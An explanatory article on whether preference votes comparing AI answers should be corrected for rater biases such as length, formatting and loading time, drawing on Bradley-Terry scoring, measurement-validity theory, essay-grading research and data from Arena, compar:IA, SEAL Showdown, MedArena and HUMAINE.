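# Rater Biases in Judging AI Answers: Should Preference Data Be Corrected or Taken as It Is?

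## How votes on AI answers become scores

Developers and researchers often evaluate AI language models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. A statistical model then turns many of these choices into one score per language model. These raters tend to favour features such as length, bold text or a confident tone, and this preference is partly independent of whether the answer is right. Evaluators disagree about whether to correct scores for these tendencies or take the choices as they are.

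Suppose someone asks how best to deal with stress. One answer takes about fifty words and correctly recommends exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep. A second answer is twice as long, uses bold headings, gives more advice, and wrongly tells the reader to sleep ten hours a night. A rater, meaning anyone who compares or scores AI answers, reads both and picks the second. The rater may have missed the error, or noticed it and still found the fuller answer more useful. The vote looks the same either way, and it counts in full towards the score of the model that wrote the longer answer. Whoever computes the score has to decide whether to adjust for the length and the headings.

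Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested pairs similar to this one, but varied length and errors rather than formatting. They had the language model GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, long or short, correct or flawed, and edited the results by hand. Then 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, compared the answers in pairs. Every version started with a score of 1000. Long correct answers finished highest at 1091, while correct answers half as long finished at 970. Long answers with about three minor factual errors reached 1032, and those with about three major errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day against stress, reached 1025. Halving a correct answer's length therefore lowered its score by 121 points, while adding about three major errors to a long answer lowered it by only 66.

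### Who votes and what they see

Most public votes come from unpaid visitors to websites. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities opened in 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes there by January 2024. By 16 October 2025, the site's text ranking, *Text Arena* (LMArena, 2025), used 1,324,542 votes covering 258 models.

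A visitor to Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for one, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or continue the conversation until one model does better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs over marks out of ten because so many different people are unlikely to share one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

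The French government runs a similar site. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes there by February 2026, nearly all from French speakers, who need no account and are not paid. Schools and universities use the site heavily. By contrast, Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's early users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Each site's ranking therefore reflects the people who vote there and the questions they ask.

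Paid raters usually judge answers to questions that someone else wrote. Wu and Aji's workers saw a question and two unlabelled answers, and had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Visitors to Arena vote on answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted, while a paid rater has to guess. But people often ask because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes in what the AI tells them.

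Raters with more education or more time are expensive, so researchers mostly use them on small samples to check other raters. Wu and Aji gave 200 pairs to twenty people with master's degrees. This group rated short correct answers (1029) about the same as long ones with minor errors (1024), and rated long answers with major errors much lower (892). Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to re-judge a random sample of Arena votes without seeing the model names. The students spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked claims with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

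Surge AI, which sells human-rated data and so has a commercial interest in the matter, reported a much worse result. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of the disputed votes, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The two checks are hard to compare because Chiang and colleagues used match-ups between GPT-4 Turbo, then the strongest model on the site, and two clearly weaker models, and people agree more easily when one answer is plainly better.

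### Ranking models and training them

Votes on AI answers, known as preference data, have two main uses. The first is ranking models on public leaderboards, which customers and developers consult to see which model people prefer. The second is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people will like the answer. They fit it to past votes so that the winning answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score millions of answers in place of human raters. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model on the votes without a separate reward model.

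The same votes can be used both to rank models and to train them. Termignon and colleagues publish theirs partly so that others can train on them, and Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers. LMArena has told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which ones companies release. A tendency among raters can therefore affect how a model writes as well as where it ranks.

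### The Bradley-Terry model

Counting wins is not enough to rank models, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena and compar:IA both use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

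Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and as a's strength rises above b's, the probability approaches 1 along an S-shaped curve. A computer searches for the strengths that make the votes cast as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and here it amounts to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 100 to every strength would not change them.

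Leaderboards usually print the strengths on the scale familiar from chess ratings, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

The curve is the same, stretched so that one unit of strength equals about 174 points. It is easier to work with using odds, which are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. A 60% win rate means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. On the printed scale, the odds equal 10^(gap/400), so the gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Odds of 1.5 correspond to a gap of about 70 points. A 100-point gap gives odds of 10^0.25, about 1.78, and a win rate of 1.78/2.78, or 64%.

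| Win rate | Odds of winning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 35 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 70 |
| 64% | 1.78 | 100 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 191 |
| 91% | 10.00 | 400 |

Wu and Aji computed their ratings on this scale too. Their long answers with minor errors rated 62 points higher than their short correct ones, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 59% for the flawed answers.

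Adding the gaps between scores multiplies the odds. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 and B beats C at odds of 2, the formula predicts that A beats C at odds of 3, even if nobody has compared A with C. This lets a site rank hundreds of models without collecting votes on every pair. The drawback is that one number has to cover everything a model does. When Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 on 30 prompts per topic, with another language model as judge, GPT-4 won about 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations.

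Analysts describe the effect of a single feature with an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of winning change when the feature rises by a stated amount. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. If doubling an answer's length had an odds ratio of 1.5, an answer that would otherwise win 50% of its comparisons would win 60%, a gain of ten percentage points. An answer that would otherwise win 80% would win about 86%, a gain of about six points, because its odds would rise from 4 to 6. Because the Bradley-Terry model is a regression, analysts can add such features to it alongside the identities of the AI models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this with length and formatting in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and called the method style control.

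In its first weeks, Arena used the Elo system from chess rather than this model, according to the research group's launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Elo has the same curve but updates ratings after every game, so an upset changes both players' ratings immediately and recent games count more than old ones. That suits people whose skill changes. Language models, however, mostly stay fixed between releases, as Roland Daynauth, a doctoral student who studies these rankings, pointed out in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The group switched to this model in December 2023, when it had about 130,000 votes, and counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. It reported more stable ratings and better estimates of their uncertainty in that month's update, also titled LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

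### Random and systematic error

More votes make a score more precise, but they don't remove a bias that raters share. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one always writes longer ones and wins 60% of the votes because raters like length. After 100 votes, the measured win rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 5 percentage points, so the 50% that equal quality would produce is still barely plausible. After 10,000 votes, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and the result is 60%, give or take one point. A million votes would narrow the range further, still around 60%. On the leaderboard, the wordier model leads by 70 rating points because of length alone.

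Random error shrinks as votes come in, but the 10 percentage points that remain are systematic error, which pushes in one direction however many people vote. The margins printed beside leaderboard scores cover only the random error. In the Arena ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026, published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site ITHome, a model with 84,109 votes had a margin of 3 points either way, against 10 points for one with 4,255. The first 30 places spanned 45 points, from 1527 to 1482, so the model in first place should beat the one in thirtieth only about 56% of the time. A 70-point advantage from length would be larger than that whole range, though it would arise only between models whose answers differ in length.

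People in the field often loosely call rater tendencies noise, and Chiang and colleagues write of "the noisy nature of human preferences". Noise in the statistical sense averages out, but a shared liking for long answers does not. Careless voting is closer to statistical noise. If one voter in five clicks at random, a model that deserves 70% of the votes gets 66%, and its rating lead shrinks from 147 points to 115. More votes will not restore the lost points, but the better model still ranks first. If raters instead favor some feature of the answers, such as length, the worse model can rank first.

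Careless voting is difficult to distinguish from biased voting using vote totals alone. In the sample that the Berkeley students re-judged, Arena users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of cases, while the two students who checked the pairs preferred it in 83% and 89%. The Arena users may have been careless, or they may have been drawn to something in the weaker model's answers. Either would bring the figure closer to 50%. Wu and Aji could learn more because they set the length of each answer and saw how the votes changed with it.

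Whether the extra 10 points are an error depends on the score's target, which is what it should measure. In the example, the target was how good the answers are. In a conference presentation of Arena, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure. If raters are more satisfied with longer answers, 60% could be right by that measure.

### AI judges

Human votes are slow and cost money, so developers often ask a language model to compare or score the answers instead. On some tasks, these AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, and on others they agree less. In Chiang and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 agreed with Arena's voters in 76% of cases. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller check, in which an AI judge's scores ranked 41 of 57 pairs (72%) in the same order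 as human raters did, after the researchers excluded 39 pairs that the raters called equally good.

Like human raters, AI judges tend to favor longer answers, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists this among their known biases. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 gave long answers with minor errors 1206 points and short correct ones 1096, a wider gap than the paid workers produced. It sometimes chose a long answer even after detecting the errors in it. Researchers therefore built some of the first corrections for AI judges. Li and colleagues cite one of these, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, as a precedent for style control on human votes. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead changes the comparison itself, so that the judge always compares a model's answer with a reference answer of similar length.

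## When a rater's tendency counts as a bias

A rater's tendency is a bias only relative to what the ratings are meant to measure. In one Arena vote, the rater chose the answer that mixed up two sizes of cake pan. That vote belongs in a ranking meant to record what people choose, but it favors the wrong model if the ranking is meant to show which model gives correct baking advice.

### Three targets for one vote

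Immediate liking is the answer the rater picks at the moment of voting. Considered preference is the answer the rater would pick after learning the relevant facts about both and taking time to reflect. Answer quality is how correct and useful an answer is, which evaluators must establish by means other than the vote, such as checking facts or running code.

The cake-pan vote accurately measures the voter's immediate liking, unless they clicked the wrong button. It probably doesn't match their considered preference, because most people would change their choice if they learned that the advice was wrong. It is also a poor measure of quality, because the vote went to the answer with the mistake.

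A rater's considered preference can also differ from an answer's quality. A rater who knows that two answers are equally correct and useful may still prefer the one with the warmer tone. Considered preferences are hard to observe, and philosophers dispute whether people always have them.

In the earlier example, two models are equally good, but one wins 60% of the votes because it writes more. Suppose the same raters would choose the wordier model 54% of the time after checking both answers and thinking them over. The 60% is exactly right as a measure of immediate liking, but 6 percentage points too high for considered preference and 10 points too high for quality. The size of the error depends on what the votes are meant to measure, so nobody can work it out from the votes alone.

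Even a leaderboard meant to measure only what people immediately like can be wrong about people who didn't vote. Termignon and colleagues say that compar:IA's ranking reflects "relative user preferences rather than task-specific performance". Schools use the site heavily, so the ranking could record every pupil's choice perfectly and still be a poor guide to what accountants like.

### Constructs and irrelevant variance

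Psychologists who design tests would use the term "construct" for both considered preference and answer quality. A construct is a quality, such as intelligence or writing ability, that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from what people do. A score has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of the construct.

Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a test can fall short. It can leave out an important part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation). Its scores can also vary because of something it is not meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance). For example, a history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. This error is systematic because the same readers would lose marks again on a second test written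 the same way.

Scores based on votes may include irrelevant variance if they count the full effect of length, since some long answers win without being better. But removing the full effect may leave out thoroughness, which is part of quality.

Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". His example was skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But American mathematics teachers had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes communication, so the skill is relevant in a test of that construct. Similarly, the presentation of an AI answer has no bearing on whether the answer is true, but it does affect how well the answer explains something to a beginner.

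Whether a tendency counts as a bias also depends on how the score will be used. Messick noted that a test's reading demands are no longer a flaw if testers only want to predict performance in a role that requires reading. Likewise, a company that wants to predict which chatbot its customers will choose has good reason to leave the effect of answer length in its ratings.

Messick rejected the view that a test score defines what the test measures. Immediate liking is nearly an exception, because a rater's vote is almost the same thing as the liking it measures. This makes it easy to measure, but a high score supports few further conclusions. For example, it does not show that the answers were true or that the raters were still glad of their choice a day later.

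*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computer science, with height as its first example. It cites research showing systematic error in the heights people give on dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Someone also has to decide what counts as height. Shoes add error if the aim is to measure the body, but a designer working out the clearance under a beam should include them.

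Their example from American healthcare shows how a good prediction can be a bad measurement. Health systems looked for the patients who most needed extra care with software that predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. As a result, Black patients made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected, and they were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Similarly, a statistical model of votes may predict the next vote very well and still be a poor measure of quality.

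Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure a construct from disputes about what the construct should be. They regard the second kind as disputes about values, and argue that people should have them openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics. Two evaluators could agree on every measurement of how length affects ratings and still disagree about correcting for it, because one wants to know what users like and the other wants to know which model is more accurate.

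*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, applies this to generative AI. It divides measurement into four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition that narrows it, the instruments that measure what the definition describes, and the resulting measurements. For a voting site, the background concept might be which model is better, and the explicit definition would name one of the three targets. The instruments would include the voting page, the voters and the Bradley-Terry model, and the measurements would be the scores.

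Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two well-known tests of stereotyping, for instance, relied on paid workers without defining a stereotype precisely, so the workers had to use their own ideas of one. Voters have to do the same on a site that asks which answer is better without saying in what respect. One may vote for the more accurate answer and another for the more pleasant one to read. Replacing the voters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to AI judges.

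### The length of school essays

Examiners have argued about essay length for decades. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw (2007) studied 2,820 essays from the SAT, an American college admissions test which at the time gave students 25 minutes to write on a set question. Word count alone explained 39% of the variation in scores.

Students also believed that reaching the second page would help. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4 out of 12, and the rest averaged 5.3. Much of this gap came from word count, but after Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for it, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Some graders may have responded to how long an essay looked as well as to how much it contained, but the study was not an experiment and cannot confirm this.

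Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-known critic of the SAT essay, had said that the test encouraged wordiness. Kobrin and colleagues, who worked for the SAT's owner, the College Board, defended the graders. They argued that a student needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that graders are supposed to reward development. They also pointed to an essay that scored 11 with 220 words, when the average was 290.

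Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tried to decide between these views using 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss students. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Raters therefore rewarded something about long essays beyond the student's general English. It could have been length itself, but it could also have been writing skill, because the proficiency measure combined school grades, reading, listening and the students' confidence in their own writing, with no separate writing test.

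In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues had 84 trainee teachers grade short, medium and long essays, chosen so that expert scores did not differ by length. The trainees rated the short essays higher, at 3.11 on average against 2.70 for the long ones. The gap was larger among the weakest essays, at 2.33 against 1.49.

The trainees might have been biased against length, or the experts might have been too generous to long essays. If the experts were too generous, a long essay they scored 3 was worse than a short essay they scored 3, and the trainees were right to mark it down. Fleckenstein and colleagues thought it implausible that beginners would be less biased than trained experts, and concluded that rewarding length is at least partly a sensible rule of thumb. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because the expert scores were their only measure of quality. Researchers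 who check votes on AI answers against expert judgments have the same problem if the experts also like long answers.

Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that the link between length and score comes mostly from the exam itself. When students have 25 minutes to write about something they have never considered, length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. With an hour it accounts for about 20%, and with 72 hours for 10% or less. Word limits may explain part of this decline. Longer assignments usually have them, so the essays differ less in length, and length can then account for less of the variation in scores.

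Perelman's point about time pressure matters for AI answers. A student who fills two pages in 25 minutes, perhaps in a foreign language, has at least shown fluency. A language model can produce 800 words as readily as 200, so the length of its answer is not evidence of fluency, and the extra 600 words add value only to the extent that they inform the reader.

Padding is a separate question from length. At the Educational Testing Service, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied "shell language", the stock phrases that students memorize to fill out an essay. For *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, they built software to detect it and ran it on more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. They then had some of the essays graded again and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. Trained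 graders can therefore reward long essays without rewarding this kind of padding. It is less clear whether ordinary voters can do the same, since they have no training or scoring guide.

### Four test cases

Suppose an answer wins a vote because it repeats its main points in different words and the rater mistakes the extra text for extra content. The vote accurately records which answer the rater liked at first. On a second reading, though, most raters would notice that the repetition taught them nothing and would prefer the shorter version. The repetition also doesn't make the answer more correct or useful, so it biases the vote as a measure of either considered preference or quality.

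Now suppose an answer wins because its headings let the rater find the relevant part in half the time. The rater would still value this on reflection. Headings don't make an answer more correct, but they improve its quality by making it more useful, so favoring them would be a bias only if the goal were to measure correctness alone. In practice, however, headings can also make a disorganized answer look organized. A vote doesn't show which effect the rater responded to, though researchers could tell them apart by timing readers.

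A confident false statement is a simpler case. A rater who believes it votes for the answer containing it, but would usually choose the other answer on learning that the statement was false. The vote therefore doesn't reflect the rater's considered preference, and it is also wrong about quality because the answer is incorrect.

Suppose two answers are identical, but a rater prefers the one that took longer to load because they assume the model worked harder on it. The rater would have no reason to keep that preference after learning that a busy server caused the delay.

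| Why the answer won | Immediate liking | Considered preference | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeated itself and seemed fuller | No bias | Bias, unless the rater values the repetition | Bias |
| Its headings halved the reading time | No bias | No bias | No bias, unless only correctness counts |
| It stated something false with confidence | No bias | Bias, if the rater would reject it on learning the truth | Bias |
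| It loaded slowly and seemed more thorough | No bias | Bias | Bias |

The entries in the first column are all the same because immediate liking includes whatever influenced the rater. But even a measure of immediate liking may need correcting for loading time if a site wants to predict what people will like in other apps. Another app may run the same model on faster servers or show its headings as plain text, and then the advantage from speed or formatting disappears.

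### Answers that load slowly

The slow-loading case has a real counterpart. In September 2025, the data company Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard based on votes from its own chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers to compare it with a rival. Both answers appear as the models produce them, without the models' names. Users can choose the answer they prefer, or mark both as good or both as bad.

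Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control based on differences between the two answers in length, amount of formatting and loading time. As the researchers expected, users preferred longer answers and more formatting. They also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI gave the direction of this effect but not its odds ratio.

The researchers suspect that users subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, rather than liking the wait itself. They add that confounders missing from their regression could explain the link instead.

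One candidate is extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking makes an answer slower and can also make it better. Scale AI found that Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on harder prompts, though not consistently on easier ones. The regression already accounts for each version's average quality by giving each its own strength. But if a version thinks longer on hard prompts, and thinking helps most on those prompts, its slowest answers will also be the ones that most deserve to win. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of thinking to the delay.

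Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking and the version without it initially shared second place, which can happen when models' margins of error overlap. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the thinking version fell to seventh and the other to fourth. With all three adjustments, the thinking version came third, so how far a slow model falls depends on what else the regression includes. Lowering the thinking version's score was right if users were only reacting to the delay, but not if its slow answers were better.

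An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing only the delay. Tan and colleagues did this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), where a single model produced all the answers. According to a later paper, *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people in that study who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, and less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Ratings after 9 and 20 seconds did not differ.

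These results support Scale AI's suspicion, since differences between models cannot explain them. But they do not show how much of the effect on Showdown comes from the delay itself, because Showdown's users chose between two answers that loaded side by side. They also suggest that the effect levels off after a few seconds, whereas a single weight for loading time gives every extra second the same effect.

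The direction of the effect was not obvious in advance. *Worth the Wait?* quotes Termignon and colleagues as expecting users to find fast answers "more fluent or reliable" and mark slow ones down. In older controlled experiments on websites, longer page delays also worsened people's attitudes and performance. An evaluator who used that research to correct for delay, instead of estimating the effect from votes, would have given slow models extra points even though Showdown's users already favored them.

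### Why length is harder

Correcting for loading time seems much less controversial than correcting for length, because the delay isn't part of the answer. The same text can arrive in 2 seconds or 20, so an evaluator can keep the text fixed and ask how the rater would have voted at equal speeds. Loading time also counts as a bias whether the standard is the rater's considered preference or the answer's quality, since almost nobody would defend choosing an answer because of how fast it loaded.

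Treating all answers as if they had loaded equally fast may not go far enough. People usually value their time, so a rater who thought about it would probably prefer the faster of two identical answers. For either of those two targets, a slow answer should then lose a little, but the correction only stops it from gaining. An evaluator who wants to measure only the quality of the text would not need to correct any further.

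Unlike its speed, an answer's length cannot be changed without changing the text. To ask how a 600-word answer would have done at 300 words, someone has to decide which 300 words to cut. Cutting repetition would improve the answer, while cutting a worked example might ruin it for a beginner. Both cuts can reduce the word count by the same amount, so choosing between them requires the kind of judgment about quality that the votes were supposed to provide.

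## Length and formatting

Wu and Aji controlled the length of every answer in their experiment. Most other evidence comes from votes on answers that models wrote without this control, so a longer answer may also be more complete or come from a stronger model. Four voting projects have measured the effect of length since 2025, and their results seem to conflict. On Showdown, Scale AI found that much longer answers usually won. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found a modest advantage for longer answers on the French site compar:IA. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, found no statistically significant advantage among clinicians after adjusting for formatting. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports that wordier answers did slightly worse.

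| Project | Raters | Votes | Method | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showdown | Registered users of a chat application | No total published | Raw win rates | Answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%; answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% |
| compar:IA | Unpaid visitors, voting in French | 127,092 | Regression with model strengths and 13 features | Odds ratio 1.083 |
| MedArena | 357 clinicians | 1,571 | Raw lengths, then regression with model strengths and 5 features | Winners longer, but no significant effect in the regression |
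| HUMAINE | Paid members of the public in the UK and US | 49,383 | Regression with model strengths, using an AI judge's scores | Odds ratio 0.96 |

The odds ratios are for a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference between two competing answers.

### Raw differences

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, so Showdown's 2,000 tokens are about 1,500 words. The two win rates do not add up to 100% because some votes were ties. Excluding ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the time.

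A gap of that size is unusual. The median answer on compar:IA has 691 tokens, so an answer with 2,000 more would be almost four times as long as the median. In such pairs, one answer is often a brief reply and the other something like an essay, so they are weak evidence about an answer that is only two sentences longer than the other.

MedArena works like Arena but is open only to clinicians, who ask medical questions. American users prove they are clinicians through a professional network or with their national provider number. Half of the votes took 55 seconds or more. By November 2025, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15% more than the median of 3,804 for the others.

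Neither comparison separates length from other qualities that tend to come with it. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any style control. If users chose it for its accuracy, longer answers would win more often even if nobody cared about length.

### Adjusted differences

Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works for compar:IA, began with 137,293 votes that had a clear winner. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the voter could see when voting. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that included a strength for each of 116 AI models and measurements of the answers' formatting, length and language.

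Their estimate for bold text depends on what else the regression includes. When bold was the only feature, an answer with one standard deviation more of it had 27.0% higher odds of winning. Adding headings, lists, emoji and code blocks lowered the figure to 19.0%, and adding length and seven measures of language lowered it to 11.0%. The last regression used 127,092 votes instead of 137,113 because some votes lacked the language measurements. The smaller dataset did not cause the drop, since the figure on it was 20.4% with only the formatting features included.

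The estimate falls because answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and full of headings and lists. A regression that includes only bold attributes all the votes those answers win to bold, even when raters preferred them for another reason. Once length is included, the estimate for bold depends mainly on pairs of answers that are similar in length but differ in bold. The regression must divide the remaining effect between features that usually appear together, with little information for doing so. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against treating any of these figures as the contribution of bold alone.

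In the full regression, an answer's odds of winning were 8.3% higher with one standard deviation more length and 16.8% higher with one standard deviation more vocabulary variety. Variety is the share of different words in each run of 50 words, averaged over the answer. An answer that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win 52.0% with one standard deviation more length, 52.6% with one more of bold text, and 53.9% with one more of vocabulary variety.

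The 8.3% probably understates how much more often longer answers win. The regression also includes the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so it partly measures length, and the regression attributes some of length's effect to it. In the regression without the language measures, length had a larger coefficient than any formatting feature.

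In MedArena's regression, the coefficient for length was 0.118, an odds ratio of about 1.13 on the natural-log scale usually used for these models. The coefficient was not statistically significant, and Wu and colleagues concluded that length adds little to how clinicians see an answer's quality once other factors are controlled for.

Their data do not support such a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.93 to about 1.38, which includes both a small penalty for length and an advantage more than four times the French one. The clinicians' estimate is slightly higher than the estimate from compar:IA, but much less certain because there were so few votes. The two projects scaled length differences in their own ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that clinicians ignore length while French voters reward it.

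### HUMAINE and the meaning of "verbose"

HUMAINE is harder to reconcile with the others. Its results come from Prolific, a company that sells human data and so has a commercial interest in showing that its participants judge well. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe how Prolific recruited participants from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, with every message going to both models to keep the conversations comparable. Participants then compared the models on four qualities, such as communication style, and picked an overall winner or declared a tie.

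By June 2026, the project had 50,769 votes with a clear winner, covering 51 models. Prolific used 49,383 of them to study what winning answers had in common. A one-standard-deviation increase in verbosity had an odds ratio of 0.96, which would lower an even chance of winning to 49%. The same increase in how well the answer achieved the user's goal had an odds ratio of 1.28, which would raise an even chance to 56%.

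Both scores came from an AI judge that read the conversations afterwards. Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge in their earlier analysis. An AI judge's verbosity score may differ from a word count, because "verbose" ordinarily means longer than necessary. A judge using the word in that sense would give a low verbosity score to a long answer in which every paragraph was useful.

Two of Prolific's figures suggest that something like this happened. First, only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. If wordiness had been measured by word count, the shorter answer would have won nearly all the other pairs, and the odds ratio would be far below 0.96. The 15% figure and the odds ratio are consistent only if most pairs counted as equally wordy. Second, verbosity had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal (−0.02). Longer answers usually contain more, so a word count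 should show some positive correlation, at least on questions that need a full answer.

Prolific says that padded answers lose, while thorough answers that run long win because they are complete. If so, HUMAINE found that people slightly dislike excess words. Showdown and compar:IA counted all tokens, whether or not the answer needed them. The same raters could therefore produce all three results.

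### Differences between models and within one model

A pooled comparison can make length look important because good models write more. Including each model's strength in the regression removes its average advantage, so the remaining effect comes from how its answers vary from one prompt to the next. On compar:IA, leaving out model strengths raised the estimate for bold text from 11.0% to 29.1%. The estimate for sentence length rose from 2.3% to 23.7%, so nearly all of the apparent preference for long sentences came from differences between models. In HUMAINE, the adjustment hardly changed the result for verbosity, which was 0.94 without model strengths and 0.96 with them.

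In a blog post, Liu (2026) analyzed about 98,000 Arena votes and found that word count was the strongest of 11 style features in predicting the winner. But when he looked only at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. If win rates measure capability, as he assumed, much of the length effect reflected more capable models writing longer answers.

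A model's win rate already includes any votes it gained through length. Suppose voters like length, and a wordy model and a concise one each win half their votes. The wordy model must then be worse in some other respect. When the two are compared, that weakness offsets its advantage in length, so word count does not predict the winner. The length coefficient would therefore fall among closely matched models even if every voter rewarded length, so the drop does not show how much of the original length effect came from capability.

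Comparing two answers from the same model avoids this problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 paid participants scored answers from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered a participant's first message, and a single model gave two answers to each later message. Among the 29,347 answers to first messages, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after adjustment for the model and other features. Between two later answers from the same model, the difference per standard deviation of length was 1.84 points.

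The smaller figure is good evidence that differences between models do not fully explain raters' preference for longer answers. But it does not show that those differences explain two thirds of the original effect. The first figure already adjusts for each model's average score, and the later answers came at a different stage of the conversation. People may care less about length once they have begun to get what they asked for.

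Even within one model, a longer answer may be better for reasons other than its length, just as the slow answers on Showdown may have been better reasoned. For example, a model may write more when it has more information about a subject, and give a short, vague reply when it has little.

### Conversations, raters and newer models

HUMAINE required at least three turns, while 89% of the compar:IA votes in the formatting analysis came after a single turn. Wordy answers might have done worse in HUMAINE because people tire of long answers as a conversation goes on, but the compar:IA data give this explanation little support. In the joint regression, the advantage of length was 10.9% in single-turn conversations and 7.7% in longer ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

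The effect of bold text changed much more, falling from 15.8% to 3.1%. Perhaps bold text helps people navigate a first answer but matters less once they have seen how each model responds to corrections. But compar:IA's users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or have found the first answers inadequate. Only an experiment that randomly added or removed bold text could show whether longer conversations weaken its effect.

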